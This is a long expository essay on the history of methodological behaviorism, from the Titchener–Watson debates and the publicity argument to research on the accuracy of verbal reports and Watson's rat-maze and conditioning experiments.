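Titchener also argued that a science of behavior could not stand on its own. If a behaviorist describes and explains a movement as a fact in its own right, he is a biologist and needs no new name. If he treats the movement as a symptom, it must be a symptom of something other than itself. Since the movement is the behavior, Titchener concluded that it could only be a symptom of something mental.

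The last step is too quick. A rat's left turn in a maze can be a sign of how it will turn tomorrow, or of a change that training made in its brain. Both differ from the turn itself, and neither is obviously mental. Watson could also have accepted being a biologist without giving up much, since he wanted to remove the barrier between psychology and the other natural sciences.

Titchener had a stronger argument when he asked where the behaviorist's problems come from. Watson proposed that thinking consists of tiny movements, chiefly of the larynx. Titchener wrote that Watson would never have had this idea if psychology had not acquainted him with thought. The movements are also supposed to be those of words, and words have meanings, which no one can observe by examining the larynx.

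A behaviorist can answer at least the first of these points by separating how a scientist arrives at an idea from how he justifies it. Hans Reichenbach drew this distinction, and *Introspection, Seriously*, a post on a philosophy of mind blog, mentions it while arguing that introspection pervades cognitive science. A behaviorist may learn from his own experience that people think, so long as the evidence for his theory of thinking is public.

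Watson (1920), in *Is Thinking Merely the Action of Language Mechanisms*, answered that he inferred the hidden process. He imagined giving a friend a cigarette case that opens only by a secret spring. The friend tries to open it for two minutes while Watson watches, then goes into a room alone and comes out thirty minutes later with the case open and unmarked. Watson thought he could safely assume that the friend had gone on trying in the same way, and that silent thinking likewise continues what people do when they think aloud. The inference about the cigarette case is a good one, but someone could have checked it by staying in the room, and nobody can observe another person's experience that way.

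### The publicity argument

The second argument for methodological behaviorism depends on that difference:

1. Something counts as scientific evidence only if more than one observer can check it.
2. Only the person who has an experience can observe it.
3. So experiences are not scientific evidence.

Watson did not put the argument this way in 1913, though he complained of "something esoteric" in psychology's methods and thought psychologists deluded themselves when they claimed to observe mental states. Ludwig Wittgenstein later made a related argument about language, which *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* summarizes. In his example, everyone has a box and calls what is in it a beetle, but nobody can look into anyone else's box. The boxes might hold different things, so nobody can check whether people are using the word correctly for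 what they find.

The publicity argument is unclear about what counts as evidence. If a woman says that she sees a red afterimage, only she can observe the afterimage, but anyone in the room can hear and record what she says. The argument rules out the afterimage as evidence. Whether it also rules out her report as evidence about the afterimage depends on what it takes to check such a report, and the philosophers Alvin Goldman and Gualtiero Piccinini disagree about that.

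In *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness*, Goldman states the traditional requirement that a scientific method must be usable by different investigators and lead them to agreement. Introspection seems to fail this requirement because only one person can introspect any given experience. Yet cognitive scientists regularly rely on their subjects' introspective reports. Goldman accepts this practice and rejects the requirement, along with a fallback version of it. In a passage quoted in *First-person Data vs. Sense Data*, he says that the introspected event is itself a datum for cognitive science, even though it is private.

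In *Scientific Methods Must Be Public, and Descriptive Experience Sampling Qualifies*, Piccinini (2010) kept both the practice and the requirement. He calls a method public if different investigators can apply it to the same questions and get the same data when they do. To show what science would have to admit without this requirement, he describes a recipe for seeing auras, in which you stare at the middle of someone's forehead for thirty seconds or more, concentrating hard, until a colored halo appears around the person. Most people who try it would say they see nothing. If private methods were acceptable, the few who see a halo could claim to be specially gifted observers, and the study of auras would be a science. *Epistemic Divergence and the Publicity of Scientific Methods* (Piccinini, 2002) calls the general risk "epistemic divergence", meaning that investigators who use private methods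 may give different answers to the same question.

Introspective reports meet Piccinini's requirement because he counts the scientist as the observer and what the scientist collects by asking as the data. Goldman's account instead makes the subject the observer and the experience the datum. On Piccinini's account, two scientists can ask the same subject the same questions. He grants that each experience belongs to one person, who knows about it more directly than anyone else, but he denies that this makes the method private.

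Piccinini argues that data need only be reproducible, so the requirement does not exclude an event that a lone astronomer records and nobody will see again. Another astronomer with the same skills would have seen it too, and we have good reason to believe this because so many people know how to use a telescope. Watson could have said the same about the man with the cigarette case.

Schwitzgebel, who had worked with Hurlburt on the beeper method, thought the dispute was only about how to describe introspective research, since neither side would forbid a study that the other allowed. Piccinini replied that the two sides should recommend different checks. If Goldman is right, an outsider can reject a report only when the subject contradicts herself. But people in beeper studies often contradict themselves, and the sensible response is to ask more questions, collect more samples and look for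 other evidence. Piccinini would also have two people who do not know the hypothesis classify the reports independently.

Hurlburt's main example of other evidence is a woman called Fran. From her interviews he concluded that she could have up to ten visual images at once, that they seemed to last for hours or days, and that she did not see figures as standing out from a background. He predicted that ambiguous drawings, such as the one most people see alternately as a vase and two faces, would not alternate for her, and he confirmed that they did not. Fran also used to watch three television sets at once, and could count money while following several conversations. This evidence is better than anything the imageless-thought dispute produced, but some of it is weaker than the rest. Presumably only Fran could say whether the drawings alternated, so that test compares one of her reports with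 another. Anyone could have watched her with the televisions, but an unusual ability to divide attention would explain that behavior whether or not she had ten images.

Piccinini's definition is also easier to satisfy than it looks. Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel both interviewed a woman they call Melanie, and they often disagreed about her experience. Piccinini says the method is still public, because Schwitzgebel would have got the same results if he had trusted it as much as Hurlburt did and asked the same questions. This sounds rather like Titchener's assurance that Watson would make the right judgments after a little practice. If people must trust a method before their results count, believers in auras could say that critics had not trusted their method enough. A public method can also be worthless, since two astrologers with the same tables will draw up the same horoscope.

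Piccinini distinguishes being public from being reliable, and he wants independent evidence as well as agreement. His view of what researchers should do seems stronger than Goldman's. But if he is right, the publicity argument excludes much less than Watson wanted. It stops scientists from taking a subject's word as final, but lets them use it as evidence wherever there is some way to test it.

### Skinner's objection to agreement

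Skinner attacked the first premise. In *The operational analysis of psychological terms*, Skinner (1945) argued against two Harvard psychologists, E. G. Boring and S. S. Stevens, who wanted to define psychological terms by observable procedures. Verhaegh (2020) uses the university's archives in *Psychological operationisms at Harvard* to show that he had been debating such definitions with them for years. Skinner complained that methodological behaviorists divide the world into public and private events and confine psychology to the public ones. In another excerpt from the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he calls this "never good behaviorism", though easy to defend. He thought it even suited the subjectivists, because it let them keep "experience" for themselves.

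Skinner regarded a stimulus inside the skin as an ordinary physical event that happened to affect only one person. He was interested in how that person learns to talk about it. Parents cannot feel a child's toothache, so they have to teach the word "toothache" using signs they can observe, such as a swollen jaw or crying. A behaviorist can study this process, and Skinner saw no reason to leave toothaches out of an objective science.

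He also rejected agreement between observers as the test of a scientific concept. His test was whether the scientist who uses the concept can work successfully with the material, alone if need be. Robinson Crusoe, for example, could find out whether he was gaining control over nature without anyone else to confirm it.

The N-ray affair partly supports Skinner, because it shows that agreement is a poor definition of science. Observers in several laboratories agreed that the rays existed, but the observers at Nancy could not tell when Wood's hand was blocking the rays' supposed path. That test, however, needed a second person to hide his hand. A scientist working alone can test his predictions, but he is badly placed to notice when he is seeing what he expects in a faint light, so a second observer is still a very good precaution.

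Private events remain awkward for Skinner's followers. Some of them treat privacy as a practical problem that better instruments will solve. *On the "Strength" of Behavior* explores this possibility with a hypothetical machine that measures a person's physiology and prints out his thoughts. If he denies having thought what is on the paper, somebody has to decide whether he is lying or the machine is wrong. The builders would probably have needed people's reports to set up the machine, so they could not simply overrule him.

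### From setting consciousness aside to denying it

Both arguments concern what psychologists should study and what they may use as evidence. Neither gives any reason to think that people have no experiences. In the main text of his 1913 paper, Watson limited himself to these questions of method. He considered whether a world of "pure psychics", Yerkes's term, would remain after psychologists had studied behavior, and answered, "I confess I do not know." He asked only to use consciousness as other scientists do, without making it a special object of observation.

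In a footnote, Watson wrote that until a few years earlier he had believed his visual images were as clear as sensations, but that closer examination had led him to deny having any imagery in the usual sense. He called imagery "a mental luxury (even if it really exists)". This is odd evidence for an opponent of introspection to offer, since he could only have got it by introspecting. *Experience and Theory as Determinants of Attitudes toward Mental Representation* calls the change a "strange reversal" that made his behaviorism possible, and traces it to a creative misreading of his colleague Dunlap.

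In *Image and Affection in Behavior*, a second paper from 1913, Watson conceded that if people think in images that arise in the brain, behaviorism has "a serious limitation on the side of method". He avoided this limitation by denying that such images exist. In a note at the end of the manifesto, he had already reasoned that thought processes are really habits of the larynx, so nothing in thinking starts in the brain, and therefore "there is no theoretical limitation of the behavior method." This reasoning is backward, because Watson was using his hypothesis about thought to prove that his method could reach everything, while admitting that nobody yet had the apparatus to test that hypothesis.

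Watson offered to grant "a few sporadic cases of imagery" to people who would not be convinced otherwise, while insisting that they needed their images no more than a few extra hairs. Titchener replied that if there are any images at all, then by Watson's own account some processes start in the brain, and behaviorists have to deal with them. He cited a recent study of recall that, by its author's estimate, covered about 200,000 images. He also noticed that if the larynx failed to show the right movements, a behaviorist could always place them somewhere else in the body. Watson had made much the same complaint about introspectionists, that they could explain away any contrary result.

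Washburn (1916) suspected that Watson denied that mental images exist because it irritated him that his methods could not reach them. She wrote that if everyone who reports images is deluded, the behaviorist is wise not to study images, but one would still expect a scientist to be curious about what causes such a widespread delusion.

By 1920 Watson no longer wanted to be understood as merely setting mental states aside. Godfrey Thomson, another contributor to the symposium on thinking, had written that behaviorists do not deny mental states but only prefer to ignore them. Watson called this a serious misunderstanding. He said the behaviorist ignores them "in the same sense that chemistry ignores alchemy" and astronomy ignores horoscopes. Chemists ignore alchemy because they think it is false, not because it belongs to another field. Watson contrasted the old psychology with the new in his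 1924 book *Behaviorism*, and according to Lowry, the behaviorist view was that "consciousness" is neither definable nor usable and is merely another word for the soul.

Watson's comparison with alchemy is ambiguous. Chemists gave up the alchemists' theories but kept the metals and acids, which they explained better. Just before making the comparison, Watson said he hoped to show how the phenomena that introspectionists call consciousness "result from the complexities of behaviour", which implies that there are phenomena to explain.

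Lashley wanted behaviorists to say this openly. In his version, a behaviorist who denies consciousness accepts the phenomena and denies only that they are a unique kind of thing, beyond the reach of physical science. He did not think behaviorists had made a case for denying more. The claim that consciousness is unnecessary for explaining behavior supported at best a methodological behaviorism. Attacks on the reliability of introspection did not settle the matter either, because a defective method can still reveal important facts, as Leeuwenhoek's did about microbes. So Lashley proposed to accept the introspectionists' data provisionally and try to explain them physiologically, which Watson had avoided doing.

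## Verbal reports treated as behavior

In 1913 Watson wanted psychologists to test people and animals under nearly the same conditions, but he still allowed them to ask people questions, because he saw no point in training a man with food and punishment to do something he would do if asked. For an experiment on color, Watson would show the man a standard light and ask him to adjust a second one until he could no longer respond differently to the two. Titchener's observers did much the same with their spinning discs, and Watson expected readers to object that he was using introspection. He replied that this was only an "abridged behavior method", a shortcut to a result he could also have reached by feeding the man for right choices and punishing him for wrong ones.

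In a footnote, Watson explained why the shortcut works. The experimenter and the subject share language, a set of "shorthand behavior signs", any of which can stand for a habit they both have. When a man says that a light is on, his words serve the same purpose as a lever press that the experimenter could have trained him to make. Watson called this the language method. He thought it had by far the most limited range of any method in the study of behavior, presumably because it works only on creatures that talk, and he objected to psychologists who made its results nearly the whole of their science.

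### The man who sees two identical reds

Suppose the man's setting looks wrong and the experimenter suspects a defect in his vision. Watson thought it was hopeless to ask him, because he would only say that both lights are reds, identical in quality. Watson would instead have the experimenter punish him whenever he responds to the adjustable light rather than the standard, keep switching the lights' positions so that he cannot rely on position, and make him continue choosing. If he learns to choose correctly, even after a great many trials, he can respond to some difference between the lights.

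The question measures whether the man will call the lights different, which depends on his eyes but also on what he means by "identical" and how large a difference he thinks worth mentioning. The training measures whether any difference between the lights can come to control his choices. When the two disagreed, Watson relied on the training result. He was right to do so if he wanted to know what the man could distinguish, because someone who chooses correctly much more often than chance can tell the lights apart even if he calls them identical.

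If the training fails, the man may be unable to distinguish the lights, or he may just need more trials. If it succeeds, the experimenter still has to vary the brightness to find out whether he is using wavelength. Titchener wanted to know how the lights looked, and success does not prove that the man was wrong about that. The lights may have looked the same at first and different after several hundred trials, or they may still look the same while he chooses on a hunch.

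Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment in which people's words similarly did not match their other behavior. W. R. Wilson played sequences of tones into one ear while participants followed a voice in the other. Afterwards they said that they had heard no tones, and they could not tell the sequences he had played from new ones. Yet they liked the old sequences better. Watson would have concluded, correctly, that the tones had affected them. But their preference cannot show whether they heard the tones and immediately forgot them or never consciously heard them.

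### Thinking aloud

In 1920 Watson proposed that psychologists study thinking by having people think aloud while they work on a problem, and he expected to learn more from this than from introspection. He observed that people recite a familiar limerick smoothly, but hesitate and make false starts with half-forgotten verses. With a completely new problem, they follow one wrong lead after another, keep returning to the facts they were given, and may blush at a mistake. He thought these errors were the same kinds that a rat makes in a maze.

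Watson's example was a colleague staying in the apartment where Watson had rooms, who noticed a strange object near a sink on the way back from the shower. It was a shallow nickel pan, about twelve inches by twenty and curved at one end, attached to an adjustable stand by a ball-and-socket joint. The colleague asked what it was, and Watson asked him to work it out aloud. He said it looked a little like an invalid's table but would never hold a tray of dishes. Perhaps it was a failed invention of the landlord's, but the landlord was a bank porter whose hands were too big for that sort of work. He got no further that day. On the second night, the two men wondered how a porter could afford to live so well, and Watson told him that the porter's wife was a hairdresser and asked whether he had seen her sign on the door. The next morning, the colleague considered a device for washing or weighing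 a baby, but remembered that the couple had no baby. He then noticed that the curved end would fit a person's neck and realized that the pan was for spreading out a customer's hair. He smiled, sighed and turned to something else, which Watson compared to an animal finding food after a search.

The colleague talked about the pan, the landlord and the baby, and never about the images or sensations he had while considering them. This was not introspection in Titchener's sense, and Titchener would have said that he was committing the stimulus error. For Watson this was an advantage, because the remarks were steps toward solving the problem and a listener could follow them. However, the episode is weak as an experiment because Watson reported only some of the remarks, gave a large hint, and could not know what his colleague thought between their conversations.

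Watson was much more skeptical when people described what they had been doing. Golfers say they never take their eyes off the ball, he wrote, but film shows that they do. A tennis player returning after ten years without practice won no games on his first day and three in a row on his fourth, yet he was convinced he was playing worse than at the start until his opponent pointed out the facts. Watson concluded that such reports are untrustworthy for scientific purposes, although he admitted it would be folly to call them useless in every case. His examples are rather one-sided, since they concern only the position of the eyes during a stroke and a trend over several days. A golfer who is wrong about his eyes may still be able to say what he was thinking about as he lined up the shot.

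### Response and testimony

A psychologist can treat the man's statement that the reds are identical as a response and ask what made him say it, which might include the lights, his eyes, how he learned the words and what he thinks she wants to hear. Or she can treat it as testimony, as evidence that the reds look alike to him. She needs some reason to believe him if she wants to learn how the reds look, but she can study why he made the statement even if it is false.

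This distinction matters because Watson faces an obvious objection. If psychologists may record that a man says two lights match, they may also record that he says a tone has become less clear or that he had a thought without an image. Every introspective report in the journals is something an observer said or wrote, so all of them are verbal behavior, and Watson seems to have excluded none of this data.

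Washburn (1922) put a version of this case to the behaviorists in *Introspection as an Objective Method*, originally her presidential address to the American Psychological Association. She argued as if mental states did not exist, although she believed they did. She pointed out that when people memorize syllables and remark on their images or distractions, psychologists are interested in these remarks as signs of something else going on in the learner. She suggested that behaviorists call introspection "symptomatic language behavior".

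Psychologists can check some verbal reports against physical evidence. If someone says that a light looks blurred, they can compare the report with the image that a lens casts on the retina. If a listener hears faint higher tones above the main tone of a vibrating metal plate, sand on the plate will show that it is vibrating in parts as well as in one piece. Washburn thought that only language could confirm reports of afterimages, double images or flicker, yet physiologists had drawn important conclusions from such reports. Charles Sherrington flashed light into each eye during the other's dark interval. If the brain simply pooled the two signals, each eye's flashes should have filled the other's gaps, but people reported no such effect. Sherrington concluded that signals from the two eyes do not converge on a single final path the way signals that control a movement do.

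Another of Washburn's examples counts against Watson's complaint that psychologists always blame the observer. The neurologist Henry Head had a nerve in his skin cut and reported that during recovery he could not tell two compass points from one at ordinary separations. E. G. Boring had a similar nerve cut and found no such loss. Boring attributed the difference to the experimental setting, as Watson said a physicist would, because he thought Head had not adequately controlled the pressure on the points.

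The best reply to the objection is that a report should count as testimony only if there is a way to get the same result without words. Watson let the man with the lights use words because they were quicker than the wordless method. Reports of flicker meet this condition, despite what Washburn thought. An experimenter could train an animal to press one lever for a flickering light and another for a steady one, then show it Sherrington's alternating flashes and see which lever it pressed. Watson listed flicker among the problems that behavior methods could solve. Reports of imageless thought do not meet the condition, because nobody knows what response to train. Psychologists can still record these reports and try to explain why people make them, but they cannot use them to prove that such thoughts occur.

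Washburn conceded part of this. She considered introspection most vulnerable when there is no external stimulus, as with attitudes, complex feelings and imageless thought, because nothing guarantees that two observers are describing anything similar. She also thought that people use words most consistently for things that matter in daily life. Anyone can understand a person who calls a tone loud or says he is unsure what to do, but only someone who has spent time in a laboratory reports "kinaesthetic imagery". The same standard also counts against Watson, because his theory of implicit speech, Washburn was sure, rested mainly on people's reports that they can feel themselves silently talking.

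### Dennett's heterophenomenology

The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned the idea of treating reports as things to be explained into a general method, which he set out most fully in his 1991 book *Consciousness Explained*. He called it heterophenomenology, meaning the study of another person's experience from the outside. The researcher records and transcribes what a subject says and interprets it as a sincere account of how things seem to her. She has the last word on how they seem, but the researcher takes no position on whether anything inside her matches the account, just as an anthropologist can record a people's beliefs about a forest god without deciding whether the god exists. Scientists then try to explain why she has the beliefs she expresses. The processes they find in her brain may be much as she describes or quite different.

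On this view there is no conflict in Watson's example. The reds seem identical to the man, and his eyes can distinguish them. But Dennett's method requires a researcher to credit the speaker with beliefs in order to interpret sounds as an account of how things seem, while Watson hoped to write a psychology that never used terms such as "mind" or "mental states".

Critics object that Dennett leaves out what most needs explaining. They take the datum to be the toothache, not the belief that one has a toothache, a position close to Goldman's in the dispute over public evidence. Dennett answers that if people are convinced their experiences involve more than their beliefs about them, this conviction is one more belief for the researcher to record. His answer shows that the record can be complete, but it does not settle whether explaining all the beliefs would also explain the ache. Experimenters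 face a more practical limitation, because staying neutral about reports does not tell them which ones to rely on.

### When to trust a verbal protocol

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, tried to say when people can report their thoughts accurately. They pointed out that behaviorists had always relied on speech, since their data included subjects saying "yes" to an example of a concept or announcing the answer to a problem. They agreed that reports have no privileged status as direct observations. They argued that psychologists who use reports need a theory of how people produce them, just as a physicist who weighs things needs a rudimentary theory of the balance.

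Ericsson and Simon's own theory is that people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items at a time. If you multiply 17 by 45 in your head, you may be able to report that you got 315 from 7 times 45 on the way to 765. If you add 3 and 4, you can report only the numbers and the answer, because you remember the answer without calculating it. Once practice makes a skill automatic, its intermediate steps no longer pass through short-term memory, so people can't report them. This explains Watson's golfers better than a general distrust of speech does. Ericsson and Simon complained that Watson had not distinguished asking people how they hit a golf ball from asking what they had just been thinking.

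Their theory leads to fairly definite advice for experimenters:

- Ask during the task or immediately afterwards, before the person forgets.
- Ask about a particular occasion and not about how the person usually does such things.
- Ask for thoughts and not for explanations. Thinking aloud may slow people down a little, but explaining makes them attend to things they would have ignored, and so changes what they think.
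- Avoid suggesting the answer. If you ask someone whether she was aiming at a certain intermediate goal, her "yes" proves little. It is much better evidence if she mentions the goal unprompted while she works.

They also held that gaps in a protocol do not discredit what it contains.

Ericsson and Simon knew of only one study in which researchers claimed that people's behavior contradicted what they said while they were working. Verplanck and Oskamp had people sort illustrated cards into two piles and state the rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people put 71.8 percent of the cards in the right pile but stated a correct or closely related rule on only 48.4 percent of the trials, so they seemed to know more than they could say. Dulany and O'Connell showed that guessing could explain the difference. Someone who knows the answer on 43.6 percent of the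 trials will guess on the other 56.4 percent and get half of those right, which adds 28.2 and brings the total to 71.8. Dulany and O'Connell also checked each card against the rule the person had just stated, and found that people had followed it on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

Following such advice does not guarantee an accurate report. Later experimenters tested protocols collected after a task and found substantial forgetting or invention in every task they tried. They recommended that researchers check each kind of protocol by experiment instead of trusting a theory about it.

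### Reports about causes

The best-known evidence against self-report concerns people's explanations of their own behavior. Nisbett and Wilson had 52 shoppers compare four identical pairs of nylon stockings and say which was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have had an effect, nearly all of the shoppers denied it.

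In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words, some of which were meant to influence a later task. For example, the pair "ocean" and "moon" made students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The eight such pairs doubled the average frequency of the intended answers, from 10 to 20 percent. The students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said their mothers used Tide or they liked the box. Many of them may have been right, since the figures imply that about half of those who gave an intended answer would have given it anyway.

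Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by considering what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs, as an outsider would. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking people to read a job application and rate the applicant's intelligence, likability, sympathy and flexibility. The experimenters varied five details, including whether she was attractive, had excellent grades, or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers said how much each detail had affected their ratings, and outsiders who had not seen the application guessed how much it would. Nisbett and Bellows compared these answers using correlations, where 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

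The readers' answers had correlations of 0.77 to 0.99 with the outsiders' guesses. For intelligence, the readers were accurate: their answers correlated 0.94 with the real effects, though the outsiders' guesses reached 0.98. For the other three ratings, the readers' correlations with the real effects were -0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about equally badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even an accurate report is not evidence of introspective awareness unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

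This is a sensible test, but Ericsson and Simon had a good objection to the questions. The effect of the spilled coffee was a difference in ratings between people who read about it and people who did not. A reader could not remember how she would have rated the applicant without the coffee, so she had to guess. Similarly, a shopper would have had to judge several arrangements of the stockings to discover her own bias. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls Nisbett and Wilson's review selective and argues that people's ideas about what the experimenters wanted could explain the data. Other critics reanalyzed the job-application study and found evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that the shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that they had mostly picked situations where they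 expected people to be wrong.

The studies still give good reason to doubt people's explanations of why they did something, but they provide little evidence about reports of sensations. Nisbett and Wilson granted that people know what they are attending to and what they are currently sensing, so their work is not evidence that Titchener's observers were unable to describe a color.

Experiments on choice blindness avoid the problem of comparing groups, because the experimenter changes the result of an individual's choice. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three of the fifteen trials he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed at the time in only about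 13 percent of these cases. Otherwise they generally explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. Some mentioned features, such as earrings, that could not have been the reason for the choice because the face they had chosen lacked them. These results concern the reasons people give afterwards, while looking at what they believe they chose. They do not show that people were unaware of what attracted them as they were choosing, because the swap misled them before they answered.

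### Reports about how people weigh a choice

People can do much better when they describe how they weighed features they were deliberately comparing. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes to rent. A table listed nine features of each home, such as its size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards people reported how much each feature had counted and which method they had used to decide. The researchers checked these reports against the choices people had made, as Watson did with the two reds.

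They estimated each person's real weights by fitting mathematical models to the 100 choices. In the standard model, the value of a home is the sum of its scores on the nine features, each multiplied by the weight the person gives that feature. But people also take shortcuts, such as choosing by a single feature or treating all the features they care about as equally important. Only 40 percent of participants followed the standard model. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, and so had probably underestimated how accurate people were.

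The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 in a third study, where people chose between real movies and then had to watch a trailer for one of their choices. About half of the people choosing homes had used only one feature, which is easy to report, but excluding these people still left averages of 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at describing their method. Between 35 and 47 percent identified it completely, compared with about 17 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy ranged from perfect to worse than chance, and people's ratings of how introspective they were did not predict it.

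These results surprised specialists. The researchers described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher value.

Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's test. They showed each of a new group of people all of one original participant's choices and asked them to work out that participant's weights and method. These observers earned a bonus for accuracy and the original participants did not, but the original participants were still more accurate about the weights, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies. This suggests that they were not just applying common sense or inferring the weights from their own choices. They might have relied on general self-knowledge, such as that they hate small homes. The researchers think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation,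 because people with more experience of choosing homes or movies were no more accurate.

The conflict with the stocking study is smaller than it looks. The features of the homes were in plain view, and the researchers had told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. The reports came after 100 choices, later than Ericsson and Simon would have liked, but they concerned things that people had been attending to throughout. In the stocking study, nobody had been attending to position, so a shopper could be right about how much she cared about sheerness and wrong to deny that position affected her. Most real choices do not come with a table of features, and Morris and colleagues accept that people may be less aware of influences that are less explicit. They suggest using subtle visual cues, whose effects would be hard to guess, to change how people choose, and then asking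 them what changed.

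## The experiments behind behaviorism and what became of them

Watson's 1913 paper argued for a method but reported few results. Psychologists had to judge the method by what he did with it, and while behaviorism was spreading he had little to show. *It Is Not Elementary, My Dear Watson* (Marr, 2013) quotes the historian Franz Samelson, who concluded that by 1920 Watson had not convincingly solved one concrete experimental problem in human psychology. Watson had some maze experiments on rats, a proposal to replace introspection with conditioned reflexes, and a study of one infant. He also claimed that thinking is mostly silent speech and that mental images probably do not exist, and later experimenters could test both claims better than he could.

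### Rats in mazes

A rat that has run a maze many times reaches the food quickly and with hardly any errors. Early animal psychologists wanted to know which senses it used to find its way. Small had noticed that two of his rats, though blind, learned the maze as easily as the others, according to the Monitor on Psychology (2012).

Watson took this further at Chicago by removing the senses surgically. In a monograph, Watson (1907) described taking out rats' eyes, removing their olfactory bulbs so that they could not smell, and removing the middle ear, which left them partly deaf. Some rats learned the maze with all their senses and were then blinded, while others had to learn it blind, partly deaf or unable to smell. He also took rats that could not smell, trained them in a lighted maze and then ran them in the dark, and he separately tested sensations from the skin.

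The rats managed despite these losses. Watson concluded that they relied mainly on kinaesthetic sensation, the feeling of their own muscles and joints moving. On this account, a rat can reach the food without recognizing corners, because the feeling of having run a certain distance sets off a turn, the feeling of the turn sets off the next run, and so on.

In an experiment that Watson published with Harvey Carr in 1908, rats seemed to do this. Watson and Carr trained them in a maze whose alleys could be shortened or lengthened. When a familiar alley was shortened, the rats ran at full speed into the wall at its end, and when it was lengthened, they tended to turn where the opening used to be.

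The surgical experiments were weaker evidence than they seemed. A rat that normally uses several senses may rely on the others when it loses one, so removing them one at a time can make each seem unnecessary. In the 1930s Charles Honzik removed several senses at once. Rats that could not see, hear or smell learned almost nothing on a maze of raised, open paths, although their muscle sense was intact.

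Surgeons could also fail to remove what they meant to remove. Carr (1917), in *Maze Studies with the White Rat*, had records from nine rats supposedly unable to smell and five more supposedly unable to smell or see. A colleague examined tissue from seven of these animals and found that the operation had succeeded in only three. Carr warned against trusting any such records without a tissue examination. Watson's experiments used different rats but were open to the same error, because a rat that keeps part of its sense of smell can still use it.

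Walter Hunter tested the muscle sense more directly with what he called a temporal maze. It repeatedly brought the rat back to the same choice point, so nothing there showed whether left or right was correct. In the double-alternation problem, the rat had to go one way twice and then the other way twice. *The Temporal Maze and Kinaesthetic Sensory Processes in the White Rat* reports no progress in four rats that had already worked on simple alternation, after 550 trials each at ten a day. Six untrained rats received between 464 and 650 trials and did no better.

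The problem is hard for a theory like Watson's because the feeling of the last turn does not determine the next one. The rat must follow a left turn sometimes with another left and sometimes with a right. Rats learn ordinary mazes, which often contain the same ambiguity, so they are probably using something besides the feeling of the last movement. But Hunter's rats spent twelve seconds between trials eating and returning to the apparatus, and a muscular feeling that fades in that time might still guide a continuous run.

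The most damaging experiments changed an animal's movements after it had learned a task. Humphrey (1951) describes several in *Thinking*. Lashley operated on rats that had learned a maze, and some could no longer run normally. One dragged itself through the maze with its front paws. Another fell at every step and moved forward in lunges. A third rolled all the way over at each turn and still made no errors. D. A. Macfarlane found that rats that had learned to run a maze could swim it with little trouble, and that rats that had learned to swim it could run it just as easily. If the rats had learned a chain of muscular feelings, these changes should have broken it almost at once. Humphrey agrees with the psychologist Robert Woodworth that "something different from a motor pattern is learned."

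Watson was partly right about rats that know their route very well. In an experiment published in 1996, Mark Packard and James McGaugh trained rats to find food in one arm of a cross-shaped maze, then started them from the opposite side. After about a week of training, most rats went to the place where the food had been. After another week, most made the turn they had practiced, which now took them the wrong way. The rats that ran into walls in 1908 had presumably reached this later stage.

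### The conditioned reflex as a replacement for introspection

In his 1915 presidential address to the American Psychological Association, Watson admitted that he had attacked psychology's methods without suggesting a replacement for introspection. He now proposed the conditioned reflex. Ivan Pavlov had shown in Russia that a dog that salivates at food will also learn to salivate at a sound that regularly precedes it. Pavlov's rival Vladimir Bekhterev had developed a version that used movements, and Watson and Lashley were trying it at Johns Hopkins. A person rests a finger on an electrode, a bell rings, and a shock makes the finger jerk away. After enough pairings, the finger jerks at the bell alone.

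An experimenter can use this reflex to test the senses, much as Watson had proposed to do by training the man with the two reds. He plays two tones, gives a shock with only one, and sees whether the finger comes to jerk at that tone alone. He can do the same with a dog's paw and compare the results.

This replaced only part of introspection, because nobody knew of a reflex that would show how things looked to Titchener's observers or what went through their minds as they thought.

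Watson soon used the conditioned reflex to explain nearly everything people learn. In *Behaviorism* he wrote that when one completely analyzes a complicated habit, such as typing or playing the piano, "each unit of the habit is a conditioned reflex". He had little evidence for this. Marr notes that American psychologists lacked replicable studies like Pavlov's until after 1927.

Watson's theory also gave reward no role in learning. Thorndike had proposed that satisfying results strengthen the actions that lead to them, and Watson mocked this as a belief in "kind fairies". He explained learning by frequency and recency instead. If an animal in a puzzle box tries fifty different things and the fiftieth opens the door, that action is the only one that happens on every trial, and it always happens last, so the animal comes to do it sooner. Bertrand Russell, who admired much of Watson's work,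 replied that animals can improve a great deal on the second trial. By then the successful action has happened only once, so frequency gives it no advantage.

One of Watson's own studies suggests that his approach lacked training by reward. He and Rosalie Rayner tried to teach an infant to say "dada" for his bottle. Watson later thought the child would have learned much faster if they had simply given him the bottle each time he happened to make the sound.

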